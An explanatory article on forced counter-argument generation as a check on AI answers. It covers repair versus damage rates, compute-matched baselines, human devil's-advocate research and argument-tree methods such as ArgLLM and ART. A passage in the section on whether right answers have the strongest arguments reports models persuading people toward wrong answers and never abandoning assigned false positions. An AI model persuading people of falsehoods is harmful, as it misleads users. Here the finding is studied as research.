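# Forced counter-argument generation as a check on AI reasoning

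## What forced counter-argument generation is and where it came from

Forced counter-argument generation is a method of checking an AI model's work. Before a claim by the model is accepted, another model or a person must write an argument that the claim is false, and a judge must weigh the two. The claim may be a final answer, one step of reasoning, or a finding such as a suspected bug in a program. The counter-argument is required even when its author sees nothing wrong with the claim, whereas a checker asked only to double-check it can report that it found no problems.

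Suppose a traveller asks a language model when a flight will land in Athens if it leaves London at 22:40 and takes 3 hours and 35 minutes. The model answers 02:15, which is the claim. The system then requires a counter-claim, which is a statement that 02:15 is wrong or that another answer is right, and a counter-argument, which is the reasoning for the counter-claim. A second model writes that Athens is two hours ahead of London, so clocks there will show 04:15. A third model, the judge, reads both and chooses 04:15 because the traveller will be reading a clock in Athens. A rule called the gate stops the system from moving on to the next step, such as booking a taxi, until the judge has decided.

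If the first model had answered 04:15, the second would still have had to argue against it. It might have written that the time difference disappears in summer, which is false, and a careless judge might have believed it. The method can therefore lead to a wrong answer replacing a right one, as well as the reverse, and much of the research on it is about which happens more often.

### The choices in every design

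The objection can cover the final answer or each step that led to it. Objecting to the final answer requires only one argument per question, but the judge must then find the flaw somewhere in a long solution. Step-by-step objections let the judge examine one inference at a time, but they create more chances to reject a sound step. If each of 20 sound steps has an independent 2% risk of being wrongly rejected, the chance that at least one is rejected is about 33%.

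Designers also decide whether the critic must disagree. If the critic may endorse a claim, the fact that it objects is some evidence of an error. A critic required to object would do so whether or not the claim was wrong, so the judge must rely on the content of the objection alone.

The model that makes a claim can also write the case against it, or a different model can. A different model may not share the first one's blind spots, but it may be weaker and make errors of its own. The judge may see the two sides together or one after the other, and order alone can affect the result. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, gave a model judge the same four candidate answers in different orders and found that both the repairs and the losses changed.

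Finally, a model, a person or a formula can make the decision. A formula computes a verdict from scores for the strength of each argument. A human judge is slower, but is central to AI debate, a proposal for supervising systems that know more than their supervisors. Some designs also allow abstention, meaning the procedure gives no verdict. A judge that only labels claims right or wrong does not correct the wrong ones. Reitich treats such a check as a classifier, which can raise false alarms and miss errors.

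### Repairs, damages and the break-even point

Two rates separate the good a check does from the harm. The repair rate, r, is the share of wrong claims that the check turns into right ones. The damage rate, d, is the share of right claims that it turns into wrong ones. If a share p of the claims is right at the start, a share 1 − p is wrong. The check then repairs (1 − p)r of the whole and spoils pd of it, so accuracy changes by

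(1 − p)r − pd

This is positive only when p is below r / (r + d), the break-even accuracy.

Take 100 answers of which 80 are right, with r = 0.5 and d = 0.1. The check repairs 10 of the 20 wrong answers and damages 8 of the 80 right ones, for a net gain of 2. Break-even is 0.5 / 0.6, or about 83%. With the same two rates, the result depends heavily on where the model started:

| Right at the start, out of 100 | Repairs | Damages | Net change |
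|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 6 | +14 |
| 80 | 10 | 8 | +2 |
| 90 | 5 | 9 | −4 |
| 95 | 2.5 | 9.5 | −7 |

The formula just counts repaired and damaged answers, so it holds for any before-and-after comparison on the same questions. The more accurate a model is to begin with, the harder it is for a check to improve it. Reitich points out that at a starting accuracy of 75%, the repair rate has to exceed three times the damage rate. At 95%, it has to exceed nineteen times the damage rate, so a check that spoils more than one in nineteen right answers lowers accuracy even if it repairs every error.

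Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, measured both rates by putting each question to a model again after its first answer. One of their results is close to the worked example. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo corrected 49.6% of its wrong answers and changed 11.6% of its right answers to wrong ones. Those rates give a break-even of about 81%, and the model started above that, so its accuracy fell from 84.3% to 82.3%. The much weaker Llama 3 8B had fairly similar rates (44.9% and 8.3%) on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, but because it started at only 71.0%, its accuracy rose to 78.1%.

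Those runs included no written counter-arguments, and pressure to find fault changes both rates. When Yang and colleagues told Llama 3 8B to criticise its answer, its average repair rate over three benchmarks rose from 29.3% to 48.7%, but its damage rate rose from 9.1% to 32.2%. By the formula, the break-even point fell from about 76% to about 60%. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, likewise found on yes-or-no reading questions that more forceful instructions to switch answers added more harmful changes than helpful ones. Anyone designing a method that compels disagreement has to account for this trade-off between repairing wrong answers and damaging correct ones.

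The rates also depend on the source of the opposing material. Reitich had one small model solve 500 arithmetic problems again after reading another model's worked solution to each. Llama 3.2, reading solutions by Mistral, corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. With the roles reversed, Mistral corrected 263 of 327 wrong answers and lost 10 of 173 right ones, and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. So r and d apply to a particular combination of models, instructions and questions, and values measured for one combination may be badly wrong for another.

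Many published experiments report only the accuracy before and after review, which isn't enough to calculate how often the model repaired wrong answers or damaged right ones. In a 2024 test by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 arithmetic problems, and the number it got right fell from 191 to 183. Reitich calculated that those totals could reflect anything from no repairs and 8 damages to 9 repairs and 17 damages.

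Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* that if the check is repeated and r and d stay constant, accuracy moves towards r / (r + d) from any starting point. Each round multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − r − d. In the worked example, that factor is 0.4, so a model that starts at 80% rises to 82% and then 82.8%, while one that starts at 90% falls to 86% and then 84.4%. The accuracy curves Yang, Zhang and colleagues predicted closely followed the measured ones over five rounds of asking again. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) derived the same threshold in *PACE* for groups of models that read one another's answers, also assuming constant rates.

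Scoring can distort these counts. A program usually extracts the answer from the model's text. If it can't extract the answer from the first response but can from the second, the result is counted as a repair even though the model's answer didn't change. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) separates these changes in format from changes in content.

Self-correction can still help. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) pooled results from several recent models and found that self-correction improved on the first answer on every benchmark, though Claude Haiku 4.5 got worse at the word game Codenames. Gemini Pro gained less than weaker models did on two hard tests. This may be because it had fewer errors to fix, or because it already corrects itself while reasoning.

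### Why the comparison must cost the same

Forcing a counter-argument to each claim adds at least two steps, writing the objection and judging it. Extra computation often raises accuracy however it is used, so a gain over a single answer does not show that the objection helped. The usual baseline with the same amount of computation is majority voting, in which the same model answers the question several times and the most common answer is chosen. Voting works when the model's correct attempts agree and its errors are spread across many different answers.

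The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reworked results that Choi and colleagues published in 2025 for 14 pairings of models and benchmarks. A single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average. A debate, in which five copies of a model read and revised one another's answers, reached 71.5%, apparently a gain of 4.5 points. A plain vote over five answers reached 74.7%. The vote also took less computation, because it used the five opening answers from the debate and skipped the discussion. This suggests a rule that *PACE* adopts. Crediting a method with a gain requires comparing it with a baseline that uses at least as much computation, but a baseline that uses no more computation than the method is enough to deny the gain.

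Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, tested 23 small models and compared a debate among three debaters over three rounds with a vote among nine answers. On MMLU, a single answer scored 69.9%, debate 76.5% and the vote 76.8%. On a test of common sense, the figures were 72.6%, 78.3% and 80.6%. Both methods generated nine answers, but debate used 3.4 times as many tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, because each debater had to reread the others' answers. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) gave both methods the same token budget. Voting matched or beat debate at 93% of 980 comparison points, and debate was significantly ahead at only 0.5%.

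Participants in these debates were free to agree, so the results provide a baseline for forced counter-arguments but don't show how forced counter-arguments would perform. Besides voting, debate also has to be compared with a single model working alone. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), a Qwen model that wrote one longer, more careful answer scored 66.7% on hard MMLU questions using 619 tokens, while a debate scored 60.7% using 17,401. On hard arithmetic, the longer answer scored 43.5% and debate scored 58.8%, but three rounds of solitary self-correction scored 61.0% using less than a third of the debate's tokens.

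In theory, argument alone should help little. If the critic has only the evidence that the first model had, its counter-argument adds no new information about the right answer, as Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves for an ideal reader. Actual models are far from ideal readers, and an objection may lead them to examine a point they had passed over. Only experiments can show whether it does so better than another independent attempt. A critic can bring new evidence if it has a document or a test result that the first model lacked.

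### Earlier experiments with people

Institutions required counter-arguments long before computers existed. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth recounts that the Catholic Church introduced the devil's advocate in 1587 to argue against each candidate for sainthood, and dropped the traditional office in 1983. Research on overconfidence provided controlled evidence that writing down objections improves judgement.

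Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, gave volunteers general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. Each person answered ten questions and stated the probability, from 0.5 to 1, that they were right. For ten more, they first had to write down every reason they could find for and against each answer. Among the 68 people in the analysis, average confidence fell from 72.0% to 69.7% and the share of right answers rose from 62.9% to 66.9%. Overconfidence, the gap between the two, shrank from 9.1 points to 2.8. This drop was statistically significant, though the rise in right answers was not.

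The gain might have come from practice or effort, since everyone had done the reasons task second and it took more work. A further experiment with 200 people tested this. They chose an answer and then wrote one reason supporting it, one reason against it, or one of each, before stating their confidence. Supporting reasons changed nothing, presumably because people think of those unprompted. Only the group that wrote a contradicting reason showed a significant improvement in calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of right answers. Its error score fell from 0.015 to 0.009, again with no significant change in accuracy.

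Many participants found the task hard. The researchers excluded 11 of the 66 people in the contradicting group for writing only or mostly reasons in favour of their answer, though the improvement held when they were included. People who wrote one reason of each kind did not improve significantly, and Koriat and colleagues noticed that their objections often only qualified the supporting reason. Asking one author for both sides at once risks producing similarly weak objections.

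The benefit was mostly that people's confidence matched their accuracy more closely. The experiment can't show how often people corrected wrong answers or abandoned right ones, because they answered different questions under the two sets of instructions.

In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) extended the idea from trivia to social judgement. They argued that several biases come from failing to consider possibilities that conflict with one's current beliefs. In two experiments with 150 people, they studied how people take in new evidence on social issues and how they test their impressions of someone's personality. Getting people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than telling them to be fair and unbiased.

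Asking for too many objections can strengthen the bias they are meant to correct. In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) studied hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as having been likely all along. Students read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, learned who had won, and listed either two or ten ways the other side could have won. In the first experiment, with 56 students, those who had to list two put the chance of the other outcome at 44.7% on average, while those who had to list ten put it at 24.1%. A second experiment, with 79 students, asked for the chance of the outcome they had read about. Students who knew the result but listed nothing put it at 58.2%, and those asked for ten ways the other side could have won put it at 68.0%.

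To explain the backfire, Sanna and colleagues argue that people who struggle to think of ten reasons take the difficulty as evidence that there are not many. Listing two counter-thoughts did not backfire, but it did not significantly reduce bias either. Each group had only about 20 people. The mechanism would apply most directly to systems in which a person has to write the objections, since a judge who reads a finished list has not struggled to write it.

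Koriat's volunteers and Sanna's students argued with themselves, whereas Nemeth studied objections from someone else and whether it matters that this person is playing a part. In one experiment, which she describes in Spirituality & Health, groups of four used computers that displayed scripted messages to discuss compensation for an injury. Some participants read arguments from a dissenter who sincerely favoured a high award, and others read the same arguments from someone the experimenter had asked to play devil's advocate. Sincere dissent led people to think about both sides, while the devil's advocate led them to think of more defences of their original view.

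Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion was unknown, one who openly disagreed with the assigned position, and one who openly believed it. All four again used the same script. Sincere dissent produced more and better solutions to a management problem than any of the three, so even an advocate who believed the position lost the effect by being asked to argue it. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) similarly found that real differences of opinion did more than devil's advocacy to prevent groups from searching one-sidedly for confirming evidence.

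A forced critic is an assigned devil's advocate, and a human judge who knows this may discount it in the same way. It is less clear how much that would hurt accuracy. Nemeth's groups worked on questions with no correct answer, and she measured the thoughts and solutions they produced, so her results don't show how many wrong beliefs a devil's advocate corrects or how many right ones it weakens.

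## One model argues for and against every possible answer

The simplest way to force counter-arguments needs only one model and one prompt. Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy (2024), in *Let's Argue Both Sides*, call their version Argument Generation. The model receives a question and a list of possible answers, argues for and against each of them, and chooses the answer with the strongest case. It therefore acts as advocate, critic and judge. The procedure has four steps:

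1. Take a question and its candidate answers k₁, k₂, …, kₙ.
2. For each candidate, write one argument that it is the right answer and one that it is not.
3. Rank the n pairs of arguments by strength.
4. Return the candidate whose pair ranks first.

Suppose the question is whether Rome lies further north than New York. The model might argue for "yes" by stating that Rome is at about 42 degrees north and New York at about 41, and against "yes" by stating that New York has colder winters. It might argue for "no" by claiming that colder winters suggest a more northerly city, and against "no" by pointing out that winds and ocean currents also affect winter temperatures. A good ranking puts "yes" first, because latitude settles the question regardless of winter temperatures. The arguments overlap when there are only two options, since an argument against "yes" is also an argument for "no". A question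 with five options requires ten arguments, one for and one against each option.

Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy expected the method to help when the right answer looks wrong at first. In ordinary step-by-step prompting, a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and it may only justify the intuitive choice. Having to argue against that choice could lead the model to pick a less obvious answer.

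A variant also asks for the hidden assumptions behind each answer, which must be true for the answer to follow from the question. In the example, "no" assumes that the city with colder winters is always further north, which is false. In theory, this variant ranks answers by how likely their assumptions are to all be true. The prompt in the experiments only told the model to argue both ways, identify the assumptions and then select an answer by the strongest argument. The variant's scores differed from the plain version's by 4.1 points on average.

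### Results on nine models and nine datasets

The researchers tested nine models, ranging from Qwen2 with 1.5 billion parameters to Llama 3 with 70 billion, on nine datasets. They compared Argument Generation with two baseline prompts, one that asked for the answer alone and one that asked the model to think about each option step by step. Argument Generation beat both baselines in 38 of the 81 combinations of model and dataset, and beat the step-by-step prompt in 47.

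Those counts include a win by either version, which gives Argument Generation two chances in every comparison. In the Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy results table, the plain version alone beats step-by-step prompting 41 times, loses 39 times and ties once. Averaging the scores over the nine models gives its change on each dataset:

| Dataset | Task | Mean change from step-by-step prompting, in points | Models that improved |
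|---|---|---|---|
| IBM-30K | Rating the quality of arguments | +14.5 | 9 of 9 |
| DiFair | Gender knowledge and bias | +13.2 | 6 of 9 |
| TruthfulQA, open answers | Avoiding common falsehoods | +2.2 | 5 of 9 |
| StereoSet | Avoiding stereotypes | +1.1 | 5 of 9 |
| Formal Fallacies | Recognising valid deductions | −0.3 | 6 of 9 |
| AlpacaEval | Predicting which answer people prefer | −3.0 | 4 of 9 |
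| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | −3.5 | 1 of 9 |
| StrategyQA | Yes-or-no questions that combine several facts | −3.6 | 2 of 9 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Avoiding common falsehoods | −4.1 | 3 of 9 |

The large gains come from two datasets. On the other seven, the plain version scored an average of 1.6 points below step-by-step prompting. IBM-30K tests how well models judge arguments, so a prompt that makes them compare arguments suits it unusually well. Its scores also measure closeness to a quality rating rather than the share of right answers. The IBM-30K scores for Llama 3 70B match those for Qwen2 1.5B under all four prompts, probably because of a copying error.

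On the DiFair dataset, Llama 3 8B's score rose from 10.8% to 58.6%, while Phi-3's fell from 71.6% to 52.4%. Both Gemma models scored 0.0% when told to give only the answer, so some of the differences may come from the form of the responses.

On CommonsenseQA, eight of the nine models scored lower when they argued both sides than with step-by-step prompting. Llama 3 8B fell from 71.4% to 64.1%, and GPT-4o mini from 82.7% to 80.3%. Only Phi-3 improved, from 66.7% to 68.0%, which equalled its score when it answered directly. No model scored higher by arguing both sides than by answering directly. Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy suggest that extra reasoning helps only when a question requires it, and that making a capable model defend a wrong option may reduce its confidence in an answer it already knew.

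The experiment can't measure a repair rate or a damage rate because the model never commits to a claim before it writes the counter-arguments. The researchers also did not compare the method with a majority vote.

The method needs a list of candidate answers. For open questions, the researchers first had the model generate candidates, on the assumption that a model that can answer correctly will include the right answer. If the list omits the right answer, the method can't select it. On the open version of TruthfulQA, GPT-4o mini's score rose from 82.3% to 91.9%, though GPT-4o mini also graded the answers. Aya 35B's score fell from 41.8% to 29.8%.

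### Why larger models gained less

Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy report mean gains over step-by-step prompting of 3.18 points for small models, 2.72 for medium ones and 0.95 for large ones. Elsewhere in the paper they give 2.92, 2.33 and 0.95. The plain version's scores in the results table give average gains of 2.9, 1.4 and 1.0.

The trend is downward in each case, but it is based on few models. The small-model group has three members. Gemma 2B gained 8.8 points, Qwen2 1.5B gained 0.7 and Phi-3 lost 0.7, so without Gemma 2B the group's average gain is zero. The large-model group contains only Llama 3 70B and Aya 35B.

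The researchers offer two explanations. Large models may already find the right answer, so the extra arguments add nothing new. Large models may also write convincing arguments for wrong options, whereas a small model's case for a wrong option is often so poor that the right one stands out. If so, a weak model should write the arguments and a strong one should rank them, which the researchers left for future work. A simpler possibility is that a model with a high starting score has fewer errors left to correct.

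### Maieutic prompting

An earlier method did more to test the model's arguments. *Maieutic Prompting* (Jung, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) had OpenAI's GPT-3 explain both why a statement was true and why it was false. The name refers to Socrates' practice of questioning people until contradictions in their beliefs emerged.

Jung and colleagues noticed that GPT-3 would often accept both a statement and its opposite. For example, it labelled both "One is a number that comes before zero" and "One is a number that comes after zero" as true. They therefore trusted an explanation only if the model gave opposite labels to it and its negation. When an explanation failed this test, they prompted the model to explain why it was true and why it was false. This produced a tree of up to 18 explanations in two layers. The program then cut every branch that did not end in an explanation that passed the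 test.

The program then gave each remaining end statement E a belief weight, using the probability p that the model assigned to "true":

belief = [p(true | E) − p(true | not E)] / [p(true | E) + p(true | not E)]

A separate small model found which statements supported or contradicted one another, and each link had a weight of 1. A standard solver then labelled every statement true or false to satisfy the greatest total weight.

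One statement in the paper is that Captain Kirk is part of Star Wars. Suppose the explanation for "false" is that Kirk is a character in Star Trek, and the model gives this a probability of 0.9 and its negation 0.1. The difference, 0.8, is the model's belief in the explanation. Suppose the explanation for "true" is that Kirk fought Darth Vader, with probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35 and a belief of 0.3. If the solver calls the statement false and accepts only the Star Trek explanation, it scores 0.8 plus 1 for each of the two links, a total of 2.8. Calling the statement true and accepting only the Vader explanation gives 2.3. Accepting both explanations breaks one link and gives 2.1. The solver answers "false" because that gives the highest total.

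Unlike the tests of Argument Generation, this experiment included a majority vote. On Com2Sense, a set of common-sense statements, maieutic prompting scored 72.5% and a vote over 20 answers scored 61.4%. On two other true-or-false benchmarks, maieutic prompting scored 69.5% and 85.2%, while the vote scored 60.8% and 70.5%. The vote used more explanations than the largest possible tree, but the tree also needed extra queries to test each explanation and the separate model that found the links.

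Jung and colleagues then tested the method with parts removed. When GPT-3 wrote explanations without being assigned "true" or "false", accuracy on Com2Sense fell from 72.5% to 68.4%, so forcing it to argue both sides added about 4 points. Accuracy fell to 65.6% without the separate model, and to 61.3% when the tree was limited to one layer, almost exactly the score of the vote. Most of the advantage therefore came from making the model examine its own explanations, which Argument Generation does not do. Maieutic prompting handles only true-or-false statements, and the researchers left multiple-choice questions for later work.

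### Does the right answer have the strongest argument?

Argument Generation assumes that the right answer has the strongest argument and that the model can recognise it. Maieutic prompting assumes less, because it can reject a weak explanation for contradicting other statements. Even so, six experts reviewed 50 questions that the method had answered wrongly and found that 42% of the explanations it had accepted were entirely factual. Jung and colleagues found that many of these questions had no clear-cut answer.

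Experiments on persuasion give some support to the idea that truth is easier to defend. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed some of them with a model assigned to one side. In 677 conversations where the person initially disagreed with the model's assigned answer, the model persuaded them 81% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 71% when it argued for the wrong one.

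The gap was larger for people who were more confident in their first answer. In the researchers' statistical model, it was about 1 point for people who were 50% confident and 17 points for those who were 90% confident. Arguments for the truth therefore had little advantage with unsure people, who most need the arguments' help. But these people read only one side and might have chosen better after reading both.

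In a further experiment by Jones and colleagues, human advocates succeeded 65% of the time with right answers and 33% with wrong ones, a gap of 32 percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded 78% and 63% of the time, a gap of 15 points. The smaller gap would fit the idea that skilled advocates can make wrong answers sound almost as good as right ones, but the difference between the two gaps was not statistically significant. GPT-5 also never abandoned its assigned position in 702 conversations. The older GPT-4.5 had sometimes given up on false positions, most often a hard-to-defend claim about how a sourdough starter grows.

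The more persuasive arguments can also be rated lower in quality. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four models debate 145 moral dilemmas and contested opinions before a model judge. All four were more persuasive when they defended the view they had expressed beforehand. But when GPT-5-chat compared individual arguments by the same model, it rated those against the model's own view as clearer and more relevant. The questions had no right answers, so these results are evidence about whether arguments are sincere more than whether they are true. The judge also tended to choose the same side of a question whichever models were debating, and Carro and colleagues suspect that its prior opinions had a large influence.

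A model that ranks its own arguments may likewise choose the answer it favoured from the start. Some evidence suggests that models are poor at ranking arguments on merit. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) gave models arguments for and against two policies. Earlier research had classed each argument as strong or weak. Most models' ratings did not follow those classes, though o3-mini and Mistral 4 Small partly followed them on one policy, drilling, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so on the other.

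Requiring an argument for every option also guarantees some bad ones. Models can defend a wrong option without hedging when prompted to, as in *Who Flips?* (2026), and such arguments can change other models' answers. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) uses a less strict prompt that lets the model return "N/A" if it has no convincing argument. The model also scores each argument for a later calculation.

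### Two-sided prompts and reasoning models

Reasoning models have since replaced the models used in these two experiments. They work through a problem at length before they answer, and may already do part of what Argument Generation requires. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) notes that models often review all the options early in their reasoning.

The baselines are also dated. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) found that 29 open-weight models wrote long answers a third of the time even when told to show no working. The most accurate of their 36 models gained 2.7 points from step-by-step prompting when compared with answers it was asked to keep short, but 16.0 points when compared with answers the researchers cut off after a few words. Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy asked for short answers but didn't cut them off,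 so some of their direct answers may have included reasoning. Users can no longer turn reasoning off in flagship models, so the 2024 comparison is hard to repeat on them.

Evidence about two-sided prompts on reasoning models is indirect. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested eight reasoning models on the American law school entrance exam, and one of its prompts required explicit reasoning against each wrong option. That prompt also told the model to act as an expert instructor and follow a set method, so comparing it with the plain prompt can't isolate the effect of the counter-arguments. *iMAD* (2025) includes a prompt better suited to counting how often counter-arguments correct a wrong answer or replace a right one, because the model answers first, must then argue against its answer, and finally confirms a choice.

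Reasoning models may also change their answers less often. In *The Cost of Consensus*, a reasoning version of Qwen3 8B changed between 2.2% and 6.1% of its answers, while other models of about the same size changed between 42% and 90%. A model that rarely changes its answers will seldom abandon a right one or correct a wrong one.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, turned reasoning on and off in the same models and found that two wrong answers to a question were more likely to match with reasoning on. A majority vote is then more likely to select a shared wrong answer. Requiring a case for every option at least makes the model consider the alternatives, although it may still rank them badly.

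Asking for objections can also improve a model's estimate of its own success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), AI agents looked for bugs in finished programming work before estimating the chance that it was correct. The average gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for a GPT model and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, at more than twice the cost of an ordinary review. Claude also became better at telling correct work from incorrect work, but GPT did not, so GPT's improvement may have come mostly from lowering its confidence in all the work it reviewed.

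## Trees of supporting and attacking arguments with a calculated verdict

When a model ranks its own arguments, nobody can see how it weighed them. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) replaces the ranking with a calculation. In its method, ArgLLM, a language model writes arguments for and against a claim and gives each one a strength from 0 to 1. A fixed formula then uses these strengths to compute a verdict on whether the claim is true. The same arguments and strengths always give the same verdict, so a person can check the calculation and dispute any number in it.

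### From arguments to a verdict

The model first writes one short argument supporting the claim and one attacking it. It can then do the same for each of those arguments, which produces a two-layer tree with six arguments under the claim. The model may reply "N/A" instead of writing an objection.

The strengths come from a separate prompt, which shows the model each argument next to the statement it supports or attacks. The model estimates how likely the argument is to be valid, from 0% to 100%. The prompt instructs it to consider both how well the argument supports or attacks the statement and whether the argument is true.

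The formula is DF-QuAD, which Rago and colleagues published in 2016. It works upwards from the bottom of the tree. Arguments on the same side of a statement, with strengths v₁ to vₙ, have a combined strength of

1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…(1 − vₙ)

A side with no arguments has a strength of 0. Let s be the combined support, a the combined attack and v₀ the statement's own starting score. The final score is

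v₀ + (1 − v₀)(s − a) if s is at least as large as a

v₀ − v₀(a − s) if a is larger than s

The score moves towards 1 if the support is stronger than the attack and towards 0 if the attack is stronger, and a larger gap moves it further. A claim counts as true if its final score is above 0.5 and false otherwise.

Suppose the claim that a museum is open on Mondays starts with a score of 0.5. Two arguments support it: the museum's website lists Monday hours (0.6), and a visitor's review describes a Monday visit (0.5). Their combined strength is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The only attacking argument is that museums in the city normally close on Mondays (0.7). The support is stronger than the attack by 0.1, so the final score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 and the verdict is "true".

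Adding a second attack, that nobody answered the museum's phone last Monday (0.5), raises the combined attack to 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. The final score falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.475, so the verdict becomes "false". The new objection reverses the result even though it is no stronger than any of the other three arguments, which shows that the number of objections matters as well as their quality.

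The formula also counts a repeated objection as a new one. If the second attack only restated the first in other words and also received 0.7, the score would still fall further, to 0.445. Freedman and colleagues avoided this in their experiments by allowing only one argument on each side of a statement, but under that limit a claim with five good objections is scored as if it had one.

### How accurate the calculated verdicts are

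Freedman and colleagues tested the method on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. TruthfulClaim covers common misconceptions, StrategyClaim contains claims that require combining several facts to judge, and MedClaim is drawn from medical exams. In one version, every claim started with a score of 0.5. In another, the starting score was the model's stated confidence in the claim. The table shows their results for one-layer trees, averaged over seven models from Mistral 7B to GPT-4o mini.

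| Accuracy, % | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 72.4 | 66.4 | 60.4 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 74.3 | 67.7 | 62.3 |
| Confidence in the claim, no arguments | 72.4 | 65.4 | 59.1 |
| Tree, claim starts at 0.5 | 66.6 | 59.6 | 55.1 |
| Tree, claim starts at the model's confidence | 73.6 | 66.1 | 58.1 |

When the verdict depended on the arguments alone, accuracy was 5 to 7 points below a direct answer. Accuracy recovered when the claim's starting score was the model's own confidence in it, and Freedman and colleagues describe the method as comparable with step-by-step reasoning based on that result. But the confidence scores alone did almost as well, and adding the tree of arguments changed their accuracy by 1.1, 0.7 and −1.0 points.

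The formula helps explain this. If a claim starts at 0.9, the attacks must exceed the supports by at least 0.44 to change the verdict, so a confident model's first opinion usually stands. A second layer of arguments changed the averages by less than 2 points in either version.

A few models did benefit from the argument trees. On TruthfulClaim, Mixtral rose from 77% with a direct answer to 81%, and GPT-4o mini rose from 78% to 81%. The study ran its strongest model, GPT-4o, only on the medical test. GPT-4o scored 85% with a direct answer, 74% when the claim's starting score was 0.5, and 83% when the starting score was the model's own confidence.

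Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, compared ArgLLM with a majority vote, which Freedman and colleagues had not done. They used a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with its reasoning mode off. The model read debates and discussions and judged 2,186 claims about how they ended, such as whether the petitioner won a Supreme Court case. It scored 74.4% with a direct answer, 75.6% with step-by-step reasoning and 76.4% with a vote over five answers. ArgLLM, with claims starting at 0.5, scored 65.7% with one layer and 64.6% with two.

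Han and colleagues also built a version that scored higher, at 78.4%. In this version, the model writes arguments from each debate speaker's viewpoint, and a separate model that specialises in choosing between fixed options sets the claim's starting probability. The specialised model scored 77.0% alone, so the arguments added 1.4 points, mostly on questions where that model was unsure. Where it was at least 80% confident, the arguments corrected 25 wrong answers but made 33 right ones wrong.

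When DeepSeek read the same arguments, strengths and starting probability in that experiment and chose the verdict itself, accuracy was 75.1%, about 3 points lower than with the formula. This suggests that arithmetic can combine a set of arguments better than a model judge does, even though the arguments may add little to a good first answer.

The basic approach still underperformed when given outside evidence. Han and colleagues tested ArgRAG, a related method that builds the tree from retrieved documents, on three fact-checking datasets. It was less accurate than a model that read the documents and answered directly, whether the search supplied five passages or ten.

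### A tournament instead of separate scores

A model that scores arguments one at a time may use the scale inconsistently, so two arguments that both score 0.7 may not be equally strong. *ART* (Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) instead has a judge model compare arguments in pairs. The judge sees the claim, one supporting argument and one attacking argument, and picks the stronger argument or declares a tie. It compares every supporting argument with every attacking argument, so three on each side require nine comparisons.

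The Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of turning wins and losses into ratings, then gives each argument a strength θ. The probability that argument a beats argument b is

P(a beats b) = θₐ / (θₐ + θ_b)

An argument with a θ of 0.6 should therefore beat one with 0.2 in three matches out of four. A program searches for the values that best fit the results and scales them to add up to 1. ART blends each θ with τ, a strength that the judge assigns to the argument separately:

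new strength = (1 − λ)τ + λθ

The main setting is λ = 0.5, which gives the two numbers equal weight. The new strengths then go into the same DF-QuAD calculation as before.

The main experiment used only one argument on each side, so there was only one match. The winner then has a θ of 1 and the loser a θ of 0. If the judge had given both arguments a τ of 0.8, their new strengths would be 0.9 and 0.4, and a claim starting at 0.5 would move to 0.75 if the supporting argument won or 0.25 if the attacking argument won. The Bradley-Terry model has nothing to estimate from a single match, and the verdict depends mostly on which of the two arguments the judge chooses.

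Wadhwa and colleagues used the same three sets of claims and five open models. The averages over the three sets depend heavily on which model was the judge:

| Accuracy, % | Direct answer | Step by step | ArgLLM | ART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four smaller models, each its own judge | 59.2 | 62.4 | 57.3 | 59.4 |
| Same four models, with Llama 3.3 70B as judge | 59.2 | 62.4 | 63.9 | 67.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B in every role | 79.5 | 80.1 | 68.2 | 74.7 |

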